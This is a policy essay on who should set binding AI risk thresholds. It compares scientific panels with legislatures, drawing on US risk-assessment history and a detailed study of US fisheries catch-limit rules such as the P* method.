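If some questions belong to scientists and others to politics, an obvious solution is to draw a line between them. American regulators have tried to do so since the 1980s. After critics challenged federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, Congress ordered a study of how agencies assessed such risks. The National Research Council published it as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. Its first recommendation was that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them (quoted in the National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin*, 2007).

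The Red Book offers only limited support for an independent panel. It recommends a conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them. The council's chairman wrote in the covering letter that the report proposed no radical change in who performs assessments, because the basic problem was incomplete data, and moving the work to another organisation would not supply the data. A new AI panel would likewise start with the existing evaluations, and independence alone would not make them better.

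Scientists also have to make choices when they assess a risk. D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, writes in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the data often leave several scientifically plausible options, and that an agency needs a stated policy for choosing among them. In Weinberg's mouse example, the choice of dose-response curve changes the answer 200-fold, before anybody has discussed what risk is acceptable. A dose of 150 millirems is one two-hundredth of the dose that doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, mutations rise by 0.5%. If it grows with the square of the dose, as some experiments suggested, they rise by only 0.0025%.

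Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argues that the line between science and policy is itself contested. In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), Jasanoff examined disputes over carcinogen regulation and found that scientists, officials and interest groups all drew the line in ways that served their own interests. Whoever gets a question classed as "science" also decides who may answer it. In *Judgment Under Siege* (2020), Jasanoff adds that assessments of complex risks typically have no single correct outcome on which everyone agrees.

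AI companies already make choices of this kind. OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers on a biology test looks technical, but it was also a decision about how cautiously to treat missing information. A company that wanted fewer restrictions could argue that its engineers should decide how to score such a test, while a campaigner who wanted more restrictions could argue that the public should decide.

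Jasanoff's criticism is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents a panel's number as pure science, but it doesn't show that the distinction is useless. A later National Academies committee concluded that the US Environmental Protection Agency should keep its general approach to risk assessment, which grew out of the Red Book. A legislature can also make some of the hidden choices openly beforehand, for instance by requiring the panel to treat a refusal as missing data. US fisheries councils do something similar when they choose a tolerance for risk and leave their scientists to apply it.

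### Which tasks suit experts

Alesina and Tabellini divide the work differently, according to what motivates the people doing it. In their model, a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck, and voters and employers see only the total. A politician wants a result good enough for re-election and gains nothing by exceeding it. An independent official wants to look as able as possible to future employers and professional peers, and so gains from any improvement in the result.

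The model therefore predicts that officials will work harder on difficult technical tasks, where people's abilities vary widely, because a good result is strong evidence of their talent. Politicians will work less hard on these tasks, because their re-election depends more on how able they turn out to be. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that experts suit technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. They give the example of Britain, where politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it.

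Luck weakens the incentive for both. Outsiders credit the official with only a fraction of any improvement, equal to the variance of ability divided by the combined variance of ability and luck. If the variance of luck is nine times that of ability, the fraction is one tenth. This is a problem for a panel whose job is to prevent catastrophes, because a year without one is weak evidence of skill. The panel's peers would have to judge its reasoning and tests instead, and they could do that only if the panel published them or gave other specialists access.

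Alesina and Tabellini also consider decisions about who gets what. In their example, a politician dividing a cake among three voters gives half each to two of them and nothing to the third, because two votes are enough to win. Voters who don't know which group they will be in may prefer an official with instructions to divide it equally. India has distributed money to its states through both an independent commission and a political body, and Alesina and Tabellini cite research by Stuti Khemani that found the commission's transfers more consistent with fairness goals. But delegating these decisions to an official works only if somebody can specify in advance what "fair" means. If officials would have to decide that for themselves, cautious voters may do better with a politician.

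AI thresholds also affect who gets what. A strict limit protects potential victims of an attack but burdens companies, their customers and perhaps patients waiting for new drugs. In the 2004 version of their paper, Alesina and Tabellini list conditions that favour leaving a decision to politicians, including uncertainty about what the public wants and a need to compensate losers. Both apply to the choice of acceptable risk. They also found that politicians do better when no small but powerful interests have a large stake in the outcome. The leading AI companies have an enormous stake, which is a reason to keep politicians out of the finding on any particular model.

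### Who should define acceptable risk for AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2024. They want regulators to define risk thresholds because AI companies also endanger people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. A company has little incentive to count those people's losses fully, and nobody outside the company gave it authority to decide how much risk they should bear.

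They also see practical advantages in stating the acceptable risk. If a regulator measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths, it can avoid spending heavily to prevent a small danger while neglecting a larger one. A risk threshold also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards. But the regulator then has to check each developer's risk estimate, and may need to produce its own.

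Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds only to inform capability thresholds. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given the estimated risk, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits. This flexibility is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that a binding limit is supposed to remove.

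The argument for preferring capability thresholds depends on evaluations being much less uncertain than risk estimates. That was easier to believe in 2024, before Anthropic conceded that it needed more subjective assessments. Evaluations may still be the better basis for a rule, but the difference in reliability has probably narrowed for the most capable models.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies principles from American law on delegation to expert agencies to delegation to AI systems. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it hands over a major question. Courts that can't judge an agency's science can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo would therefore allow technical work on thresholds to be delegated under clear guidance, though an accountable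 human might still have to accept or reject the result. Critical risk thresholds might be too important to delegate to an AI without close human direction.

Most regulators are unelected, though, and their legitimacy comes from a statute that elected people passed. A scientific panel could have the same kind of legitimacy if a legislature told it clearly what to decide. The objection to letting scientists choose the acceptable risk therefore applies mostly when they have no such instructions.

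### A worked example: 1 in 10,000

A legislature might prohibit AI models from creating more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. It seems that a scientist could simply apply this rule.

Nobody could confirm by waiting that the yearly chance of such an event is below 1 in 10,000, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without one. Ten years with no event would rule out only yearly chances above about 26%, and no model stays in use unchanged for that long.

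Analysts would have to build up an estimate instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups a year seriously try to use the model for a biological attack. Each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. A group that gets past them has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack it could not otherwise have managed, and one such attack in ten kills at least 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. The developer could comply by halving the failure rate of its safeguards.

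| Part of the rule | Status |
|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 | Chosen |
| Whether the limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry | Chosen |
| Whether to count only the danger that the model adds | Chosen |
| How often testers get past the safeguards | Measured |
| How much the model helps people in trials | Measured |
| How many groups will try | Judged, partly from intelligence |
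| How likely an attack is to succeed, and to kill 1,000 people | Judged |
| How sure the panel must be that the risk is below the limit | Chosen |

Even the measured parts need some judgement, since real attackers may be more skilled or more persistent than testers. The parts that rest mainly on judgement matter more. If the number of groups, the chance of success and the chance of mass death could each be three times higher or lower, the estimate could be 27 times higher or lower, ranging from about 1 in 135,000, well within the limit, to about 1 in 185, far above it. A panel that used the low estimate would approve the model, one that used the middle estimate would make the developer improve its safeguards, and one that used the high estimate would probably block the model. Somebody has to choose which estimate to use, and that choice could matter more than the 1 in 10,000 limit.

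The limit has no obvious scientific basis. Koessler and colleagues report that British authorities treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss agency sets the unacceptable level at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The Dutch nuclear formula also gives 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths, because it deliberately treats a large accident as worse than the same number of deaths spread across small ones. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their figures from other industries or countries, and few systematically compared costs and benefits.

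The effect of a risk limit also depends on what it covers. If five companies each created a separate 1 in 10,000 risk per year, the combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,000. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. An AI regulator that wanted a limit for the whole industry would have to divide it among competitors, which is a political task.

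The same arithmetic can produce a capability threshold. If the safeguards fail 10% of the time and the other estimates stay the same, the model stays within the limit only if it gives a group no more than a 0.5% chance of success. Testers can't measure that chance directly, so they would need a substitute, such as whether the model can do the work of a scarce specialist. A panel could then decide whether a model had reached that level without estimating the number of terrorists each time. Somebody would still need to revisit the calculation when attackers, defences or safeguards changed.

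### How each side can answer the other

Supporters of a binding panel can accept that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value choice. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they develop or release a model. Refusing to delegate it to a panel would leave it with companies rather than return it to voters. A legislature would have more control than it has today if it chose the limit, told the panel how to treat uncertainty and kept the power to change the law.

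The critic's best reply is that the calculation above leaves too much room for judgement. If reasonable assumptions can move an estimate from 1 in 135,000 to 1 in 185, a binding number only moves discretion to whoever picks the assumptions, where voters are less likely to notice it. A government can also bind itself without asking scientists for a probability. For example, it could write a 90-day wait into law, and developers would know what to expect.

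But someone would still have to decide which models a fixed wait covers, and that decision requires a technical finding. The disagreement is then about whether competent scientists, working separately from the same evidence, would usually reach the same finding. If they would, politicians who keep the power to overrule it gain little and lose the benefit of a credible promise. On present evidence, scientists might often agree about whether a model can break into a specified network. They are much less likely to agree about the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, so a legislature that made both findings binding would give the second far more authority than the science justifies.

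## Turning an estimate into a binding limit: the US fisheries rule

For thirty years, American fishery councils could legally set catches above the level their scientists advised. Congress created the councils in what is now the *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act* (1976). Foreign fleets were fishing just outside state waters, so the Act extended federal control of fisheries to 200 nautical miles offshore. American boats soon replaced the foreign ones, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the domestic fleet grew so quickly that it contributed to the overfishing of many stocks. The Act also gave the councils mixed instructions, since its purposes include both conserving fish and helping the American industry develop underused fisheries.

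In 1996 Congress added requirements to end overfishing and rebuild overfished stocks, usually within ten years. Some councils responded by adopting control rules, which are formulas agreed in advance that turn an assessment into a limit. But the scientists' recommended catch was still advisory, and environmentalists complained that many councils' plans allowed too much fishing. In 2004 the U.S. Commission on Ocean Policy, which Congress had set up to review the country's ocean laws, called for making the scientists' recommendations binding on councils.

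Congress agreed in its 2006 amendments. Under the U.S. Code, a council's annual catch limits now "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of its scientific committee or a peer review process. Congress did not explain which recommendation applies if the committee and the peer reviewers disagree. It gave the councils until the end of 2011 to have limits in place for all federally managed fisheries, with a few exceptions, such as species that live only about a year.

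The binding part of the law is therefore very short. Most of the method is in federal guidelines, which are advisory and lack "the force and effect of law" under the Act, as reproduced by NOAA. The agency issued its first instructions for the new limits in January 2009, in *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines*, and revised them in 2016 to give councils more flexibility. Officials can improve the method without a new law from Congress, which is useful when the science is young. They can also weaken it in the same way, although councils would still have to prevent overfishing and stay within their scientists' recommendations.

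### From a stock assessment to a fishing season

| Step | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock assessment | Assessment scientists, with review by the scientific committee | An estimate of the population and how heavily people fish it |
| Overfishing limit | Scientists, using criteria in the council's plan | The catch above which overfishing occurs |
| Acceptable biological catch | The scientific committee, using the council's control rule | The highest catch the council may allow |
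| Annual catch limit | The council, subject to federal approval | The legal limit for the year |
| Annual catch target (optional) | The council | A lower figure to aim for |
| Accountability measures | The council designs them; the federal agency can close the fishery | A response to an actual or expected overrun |

The overfishing limit is the estimated size of a fish population multiplied by the estimated share that people can catch each year without reducing the stock's long-term yield. In a simplified example, if a population weighs 10,000 tonnes and can sustain a yearly catch of 10%, the limit is 1,000 tonnes. If scientists have overestimated the population by 50%, the limit will also be 50% too high.

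The scientific committee then recommends an acceptable biological catch at or below the overfishing limit. It calculates this catch with a control rule that the council has adopted after consulting the committee. Under the guidelines compiled by NOAA Fisheries (2018), the committee may depart from the rule's result, for example because too few young fish are surviving, but it must explain why. The council, however, is bound by the limit the committee recommends.

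Some councils leave more room for the committee's judgement than others. In the North Pacific, the scientists use "risk tables" to record concerns that the assessment model does not capture, such as a sudden change in the ecosystem. A high score can justify a lower catch. Joyce (2023), in *Regional Fishery Management Councils Summary of Risk Policies or Equivalents*, reports that the North Pacific committee refused to attach a standard reduction to each score, because the same score can have different causes in different stocks. The committee also wanted such reductions to be rare, and reasoned that if they became common, someone should re-examine the assessment or the rule.

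After receiving the scientists' recommendation, the council sets the annual catch limit. It can set the limit below the recommended figure to leave food for other species, to keep the market stable, or for other economic and social reasons. It also decides how to share the catch, for example by giving commercial boats 60% and recreational anglers 40%, as long as the two shares together stay within the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026) lists the legal standards for such a division, which must be fair and equitable, promote conservation and keep anyone from acquiring an excessive share. The scientists' recommendation limits only the total catch, so the council still decides how to divide it, which may be the decision fishermen care about most.

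In addition to the scientists' buffer for errors in estimating the stock, a council may allow for errors in controlling the boats by setting a catch target below the limit. Managers may receive catch reports late, for instance, or not at all. A council that expected such problems could set a limit of 880 tonnes and a target of 800.

If the catch is approaching the limit, the federal agency can close the fishery, provided the council's plan gives it that power. Councils can also reduce the number of fish each angler may keep or the amount a boat may land per trip. After an overrun, the council has to correct the cause. For a stock that is being rebuilt, the guidelines normally call for subtracting the whole overrun from the next year's limit. If catches exceed the limit more than once in four years, the council should re-examine its whole system for that stock.

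To soften sudden cuts, the guidelines let a council write a control rule that phases in a change over up to three years, or one that carries part of an unused catch into the next year. The permitted catch may not exceed the overfishing limit in either case, so a fleet can get time to adjust only by using up some of the buffer.

### How the P* method sets the buffer

A committee that recommended "a cautious amount" below the overfishing limit would also be deciding how much risk to run. The P* method, which several councils use, separates that choice from the science. The council chooses P* ("P-star"), the chance of overfishing it will accept if boats take the full acceptable biological catch. The scientists supply σ (sigma), which measures the uncertainty in their estimate of the overfishing limit. Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008) proposed a method of this general kind to satisfy the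 new law in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, and wanted managers to state explicitly the risk they would accept.

The usual version assumes that errors are lognormal, so the true limit is as likely to be twice the estimate as half of it. With σ = 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true limit is between 61% and 165% of the estimate. With σ = 1.0, that range widens to between 37% and 272%.

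Overfishing occurs when the catch is higher than the true limit. So the council needs a catch for which the chance that the true limit is lower equals P*. Under the lognormal assumption, that chance is Φ(ln(catch ÷ estimated limit) ÷ σ), where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Setting this equal to P* and solving for the catch gives:

acceptable catch = overfishing limit × exp(zσ)

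Here z is the point on the bell curve with a share P* of the area to its left. It is −0.253 for a P* of 0.40 and −0.674 for 0.25. For an estimated overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes, the acceptable catches are:

| Tolerated chance of overfishing (P*) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 0.45 | 939 tonnes | 882 tonnes |
| 0.40 | 881 tonnes | 776 tonnes |
| 0.25 | 714 tonnes | 509 tonnes |

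With P* at 0.40, doubling σ lowers the acceptable catch by 105 tonnes, although the best estimate of the stock hasn't changed. At 0.25, it lowers the catch by 205 tonnes. This gives the fishing industry a reason to want better surveys. The effect disappears if the council tolerates even odds of overfishing, a P* of 0.50, because z is then zero and the acceptable catch equals the estimate however poor the estimate is.

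The guidelines allow a P* of up to 0.50, and the Pacific council has capped its own at 0.45. Odds this high are easier to defend because P* is the chance of catching somewhat too much in a year, which is much less serious than the collapse of the stock. Managers can also usually cut the catch after the next assessment if they have allowed too much. A tolerance of 0.45 would be much harder to defend if one overrun could do irreversible harm.

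The council can also make P* depend on the condition of the stock. In the Mid-Atlantic, P* is 0.45 when the population is at its target size and falls in a straight line to zero at a tenth of that size. At 55% of the target, the tolerated chance of overfishing is 22.5%. For very abundant stocks, P* rises to 0.49 because the council wanted fishermen to benefit more from plentiful species such as scup and black sea bass.

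### The formula on the Pacific coast

The Pacific council's scientists put stocks into three categories by data quality. The starting σ is 0.5 for the best-studied stocks and 1.0 for those with moderate data. It then grows by 7.5% of the starting value for each further year without a new assessment. Delaying an unwelcome assessment therefore lowers the acceptable catch, even if the estimated limit stays the same. For a well-studied stock with an overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes and a P* of 0.40, the acceptable catch would fall from 881 tonnes in the first year to 848 in the fifth and 809 in the tenth.

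The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Preferred 2021 and 2022 Harvest Specifications* (2020) shows how data quality affects the buffer. With the same P* of 0.40, the buffer was 14.4% for yelloweye rockfish, a well-studied stock, and 26.7% for arrowtooth flounder, which had poorer data. The flounder's buffer reduced its overfishing limit of 13,551 tonnes to an acceptable catch of 9,933 tonnes. Both buffers match the formula for a four-year-old assessment.

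The council's choice of P* matters too. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Draft Harvest Specifications Sections of the Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2024) compares two options for rex sole, a flatfish with an estimated overfishing limit of 5,206 tonnes in 2025. With the existing P* of 0.40, the acceptable catch was 3,967 tonnes. With 0.45 it was 4,550 tonnes, or about 15% more. (The assessment was two years old, so σ had grown from 1.0 to 1.075, and the formula reproduces both figures to within a few tonnes.)

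The argument for the higher figure was economic, as it would give trawlers more flexibility if their fishery expanded. But scientists projected that the higher P* would leave the stock at 33% of its unfished level by 2034, compared with 39% under the lower one. Both are above the 25% target. The council chose the higher figure, 0.45, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2025-26*. This seems to be the division of labour the method is meant to produce. The council openly accepted more risk for a stated reason and did not need to dispute the scientists' estimate to get a higher catch.

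But a new estimate can change the limit far more than P* does. When scientists assessed shortspine thornyhead in 2023, they cut its overfishing limit from 3,177 tonnes to 940. The catch limit for 2023 had been 2,078 tonnes. For 2025, the council could choose 711 tonnes, with a P* of 0.40, or 815, with a P* of 0.45. These options differed by about 100 tonnes, but both were over 1,200 tonnes below the 2023 catch limit. For sablefish, the new assessment more than tripled the coastwide limit under the default rule, from 10,824 tonnes to 36,545.

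The binding limit forced the council to change its catch limit for Dover sole. Since 2015 the council had kept the catch limit at 50,000 tonnes, which made it easier for fishermen and processors to plan ahead. Updated projections then put the acceptable biological catch, the scientific ceiling, at 47,424 tonnes for 2025 and 42,457 for 2026. The council's analysts called the old limit "untenable" because it was now above that ceiling, and the council abandoned it, which an advisory rule would not have required.

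The estimates can also improve between assessments. In January 2026 federal officials issued an emergency rule that temporarily raised that year's limits for shortspine thornyhead, canary rockfish and petrale sole. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), newer projections showed more fish than the assessments behind the original limits. These were "catch-only" projections, which replace assumed catches with actual ones. *Fisheries Off West Coast States* (Federal Register, 2026) extended the increase in June. So a binding system can respond quickly to good news without giving anyone the power to overrule the science. Catch-only projections don't reset σ, however, so a stock's limit is still reduced for the age of its last full or updated assessment.

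### When the scientists' uncertainty is too small

The P* method works only if σ is realistic. The Gulf council's 2012 rule based uncertainty for the best-studied stocks on how much the assessment model's output changed when selected inputs were varied. For most of these stocks, the resulting acceptable catch was only 2% to 6% below the overfishing limit. Joyce reports that both the council and its scientists thought this margin was too small.

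If the Gulf council had been using a P* of 0.40, buffers of that size would imply a σ of roughly 0.08 to 0.24, less than half the Pacific's figure for its best-studied stocks. The gap probably reflects uncertainty the Gulf's models could not measure, rather than better knowledge of the fish. A model can measure how its answer changes with the inputs someone chose to vary, but not how wrong it would be if its basic assumptions were false. For several stocks, the Gulf scientists stopped using the rule and recommended the catch from fishing at 75% of the maximum sustainable rate. They later proposed replacing the rule with one like the Pacific's, where σ comes from outside the individual assessment.

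In the South Atlantic, the scientists objected instead that their rule mixed the evaluation of uncertainty, which was their job, with the choice of risk tolerance, which was the council's. The revised rule that the council approved in December 2022 separates the two more clearly. The scientists place a stock in a category based on the available information, and the council specifies P* based on the stock's abundance and vulnerability to overfishing.

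Both sides still have to use judgement, even with separate roles. Somebody has to choose the starting σ, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the acceptable catch from 881 tonnes to 838 for the 1,000-tonne stock with a P* of 0.40. A designer who copied the formula would need to specify who sets the starting σ, what evidence they must use, and how often they must compare it with past errors.

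### Rules for stocks that nobody has assessed

Congress required limits even where scientists knew very little. In 2011 the federal government listed 537 stocks and groups of stocks. For 188 of them it had a definition of overfishing but too little information to say whether overfishing was happening.

Councils deal with this by sorting stocks into tiers. Scientists can apply P* or something like it to stocks with a full assessment. For stocks with less information, they use a simpler method, usually with a larger buffer. The Western Pacific council has five tiers and the Caribbean council has four. At a P* of 0.40, the buffer on the Pacific coast is about 40% for a data-poor stock and about 12% for a well-studied stock with a recent assessment.

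In the Gulf, the middle tier covers stocks for which scientists can estimate an overfishing limit only by an alternative method. According to the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019), the council may choose a 50%, 40% or 30% risk of exceeding that limit. The default is 30%, the most cautious option. Stocks in the lowest tier have no quantitative assessment, and the scientists decide whether recent catches look stable and safe or may be unsustainable.

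Sometimes scientists can't estimate an overfishing limit. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) recognised that uncertainty would be "very difficult (or impossible)" to quantify fully in some cases, and wrote a separate rule for those cases that relies on catches. NOAA Fisheries explains that a committee in this position may recommend a catch based on past levels it considers sustainable.

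This keeps the system running, and the resulting limit is just as binding as one from a full assessment. But it reflects past catches more than the condition of the stock. A steady catch of 200 tonnes a year for a decade may mean that the stock is healthy, or that boats have been steadily depleting it. Lowering the limit to 150 tonnes would needlessly cost fishermen income in the first case and would help in the second, though perhaps not enough.

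Placing a stock in a lower tier doesn't guarantee a lower limit either, because the new method may also change the estimate. For quillback rockfish off California, the default rule for 2025 gave an overfishing limit of 1.52 tonnes and an acceptable catch of 1.26 tonnes. The state's wildlife department proposed using the larger buffer for data-poor stocks, with a P* of 0.40. But the overfishing limit in its proposal was 8.41 tonnes, so even after a 40% reduction the acceptable catch would have been 5.06 tonnes, four times the default.

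Councils can also manage several species as one group. They may choose an "indicator" stock that scientists can assess and use it to judge the others. The guidelines advise choosing one of the more vulnerable species as the indicator or managing the whole group more cautiously, because a limit that suits a hardy species could allow a fragile one caught in the same nets to be wiped out.

### Binding the formula instead of the panel

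The American law binds councils to whatever their scientists recommend each time. Another approach is to agree on the control rule beforehand and commit to using its results. The experts then do most of their work before the rule takes effect and have less discretion over each year's number.

To test candidate rules, scientists simulate fish populations whose true size they know. They generate the kind of imperfect survey and catch data that real managers would have, feed the data into a rule, and remove the catch it allows from the simulated population. They repeat this for decades of simulated time and under many assumptions, such as slow growth, biased surveys or unreported fishing. Managers can then choose a rule by comparing how often each one leads to overfishing, how much fish it yields and how sharply catches change from year to year.

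*An evaluation of acceptable biological catch (ABC) harvest control rules* (Wiedenmann, Wilberg and colleagues, 2016) tested American-style rules this way. Rules with a buffer for scientific uncertainty limited how often overfishing occurred across the scenarios. Modest buffers were generally enough, though larger ones left more fish in the sea. The Mid-Atlantic council also had simulations run before it changed its P* policy. In 2017 Wiedenmann compared five options for summer flounder, scup and butterfish, and in 2019 he and two economists examined further options and their economic effects. The council adopted its present policy that December. The simulations could show the trade-off between fish and income, but the council had to decide how to balance the two.

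International bodies have gone further. In the 1980s, scientists at the International Whaling Commission often couldn't agree on assessments, so several teams designed competing rules and tested them on whale populations simulated over 100 years. The resulting Catch Limit Algorithm needs only past catches and survey estimates of abundance. It allows no catch if the estimated population is below 54% of its level before whaling. If nobody carries out new surveys, an accompanying rule phases out the catch. This is a stricter response to missing data than the Pacific council's growing σ.

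The commission accepted the wider procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set commercial catches, because its ban on commercial whaling remains in force. Norway, which objected to the ban, bases its own catch limits on a version of the algorithm and has retuned it to allow larger catches. Good testing can't prevent such retuning, and anyone who can change a formula's settings has much the same power as someone who can override its result.

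Southern bluefin tuna is a better example of a tested rule in use. The countries that fish for it chose a rule in 2005, but then found evidence of large unreported catches over many years, which undermined the data behind the rule. They adopted a new one in 2011, when the spawning population was a small fraction of its unfished size. The new rule aimed for a 70% chance of rebuilding the population to 20% of its unfished size by 2035. It used data specified in advance to set the total catch for three years at a time, and limited how much that total could change each time. In 2019 the countries replaced it with a rule that uses newer kinds of data, including genetic tagging of young fish.

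Atlantic bluefin tuna followed in 2022. Fish from the eastern and western spawning populations mix in the ocean, and scientists are unsure how much, so they tested candidate rules against different amounts of mixing and looked for one that performed acceptably across them. Member countries then used the chosen rule to set catch limits for 2023 to 2025.

A formula agreed in advance makes lobbying harder, since a country that dislikes this year's catch limit has to reopen the whole rule to change it. The limit is also predictable, which helps fishing companies plan. But simulation protects only against the problems it includes. The tuna rules therefore include a procedure for "exceptional circumstances", under which scientists check whether events have moved outside the range they tested and can advise departing from the formula. A body that adopts such a clause has to decide who may invoke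 it and what limit applies in the meantime, because a clause that is easy to invoke would make the formula advisory rather than binding.

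## Checking whether binding limits reduced overfishing

The federal overfishing list included 41 domestic fish stocks in 2007, the year after Congress made the scientists' recommended catch a ceiling, and 15 in the count for 2025. Overfishing has become rarer in American waters, and the best available study suggests that strict federal law helped depleted stocks recover. The binding ceiling's contribution is much less clear, because Congress adopted it together with several other rules, boats had started taking less from depleted stocks years earlier, and nobody seems to have separated the ceiling's effect from the rest.

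### The US overfishing list since 2007

NOAA Fisheries' *Ending Overfishing Through Annual Catch Limits* reports that only 11 of the 41 stocks listed in 2007 were still on the list by 2015. That is a fall of nearly three-quarters, but it leaves out stocks added in between. The whole list had 28 stocks at the end of 2013 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorization Issues for the Magnuson Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act*) and 30 in the count for 2017 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low*, 2018). The whole list therefore shrank by about a quarter in the first decade and by half in the eight years after that.

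Tracking only the original 41 stocks would probably show some improvement under any law. A few will have been listed because of one bad year or an overly pessimistic assessment, and those would tend to drop off the list anyway.

The table's figures for the more recent years come from Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters* (2022), a NOAA Fisheries release (2023), NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*, and Cooke (2026), in *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low* (2025). The percentages are shares of the stocks whose status scientists know.

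| Year | Subject to overfishing | Share | Overfished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 41 (domestic only) | – | – | – |
| 2013 | 28 | 9% | 40 | 17% |
| 2017 | 30 | 9% | 35 | 15% |
| 2022 | 24 | 7% | 48 | 19% |
| 2023 | 21 | 6% | 47 | 18% |
| 2024 | 23 | 6% | 42 | 16% |
| 2025 | 15 | 4% | – | – |

Cooke describes the 15 stocks as 4% of the 522 that the agency tracks, but 15 out of 522 is about 3%. The 4% matches the 372 stocks for which scientists could say, at the end of 2024, whether overfishing was happening. *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data* (Grimm, 2026) reports that a record 96% of stocks are not subject to overfishing, which also matches that smaller group. Scientists could say whether a stock's population was too small in only 263 cases, about half of the 522. Among the stocks that fishermen target most, close to nine in ten have a known status on each measure.

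The overfished column shows much less progress. The share of populations that are too small was 17% in 2013 and 16% in 2024, while the number of them rose slightly. This is partly because populations recover slowly. Of the 48 stocks in rebuilding plans at the end of 2024, ten had grown enough to leave the overfished list but had not reached their targets. NOAA Fisheries also counts 51 stocks that have fully recovered since 2000, but new stocks have joined the list as others have left.

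A stock's status can also change because scientists revise the standard for judging it, even if the fish population stays the same. Western Atlantic sailfish joined the overfished list in 2024 because an international assessment used a more conservative threshold, and one of the two stocks that officials declared rebuilt in 2022 qualified because scientists had changed its reference points. Some changes also do not reflect the work of an American council. The eight stocks that left the overfishing list in 2025 included two that many countries fish, Atlantic blue marlin and a silky shark stock in the western and central Pacific.

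The reported status of fish stocks can also be out of date. In November 2026 federal officials announced that four stocks of Atlantic cod off New England were overfished and that two of them were also subject to overfishing. The underlying assessments used data only up to 2023, according to Headwaters Wire's *US fisheries service finds four Atlantic cod stocks overfished* (2026). The announcement came two weeks after NOAA Fisheries (2026) published the record-low count for 2025. The agency usually publishes its report in the spring, but at the end of October 2025 Ocean Conservancy complained in *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) that the report for 2024 had still not appeared.

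The ceiling binds the councils, but boats can still catch more than a council allows. According to NOAA Fisheries, they exceeded 11% of catch limits in the figures to the end of 2015 and about 8% of some 390 limits a year later. In 2024, catches exceeded the limits for about 9% of stocks. Some overruns happen because boats fishing for one species catch more of another than expected, and others because there are more fish in the water than scientists thought. An overrun doesn't always amount to overfishing, since the limit is normally set below the catch level that counts as overfishing. But an overrun did put blueline tilefish off the southern Atlantic coast on the overfishing list in 2024, and the stock came off the list in 2025.

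### Where governments may exceed the advice

European ministers have no such ceiling when they agree each year on a total allowable catch for each commercial stock. They first receive advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. New Economics Foundation (2016), a British think tank, found that on average seven in ten of the limits set between 2001 and 2015 were above the scientific advice, and that the limits averaged 20% above it. Denmark and the United Kingdom received the most tonnes above the advice, while Spain and Portugal received the largest percentage increases over it.

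*Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* extends the analysis to 2019. It finds that six in ten limits over the longer period were above the advice, but that the excess fell from 39% to 10%.

The P* formula, which sets the American buffer, can illustrate how such gaps could affect the risk of overfishing. For the stock with an estimated overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.5, the recommended catch of 881 tonnes carries a 40% chance of overfishing. If ministers added 39% to that catch, the chance would rise to about 66%. Adding 20% would raise it to 54%, and adding 10% would raise it to 47%. ICES does not use this formula, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates for any European stock. By this measure, ministers in 2001 were making overfishing likely, and by 2019 they were using up roughly the buffer that a moderately cautious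 American council would have left.

Europe's improvement makes it harder to credit the American ceiling with the whole American improvement. European ministers moved much closer to their scientists' advice while remaining free to ignore it. They faced new pressure after the EU amended its fisheries law in 2013 to call for sustainable fishing rates by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. A legal goal with a deadline, combined with campaigners who publish the gap between advice and decisions every year, may achieve a good part of what a binding limit would, although it did not close the gap in Europe.

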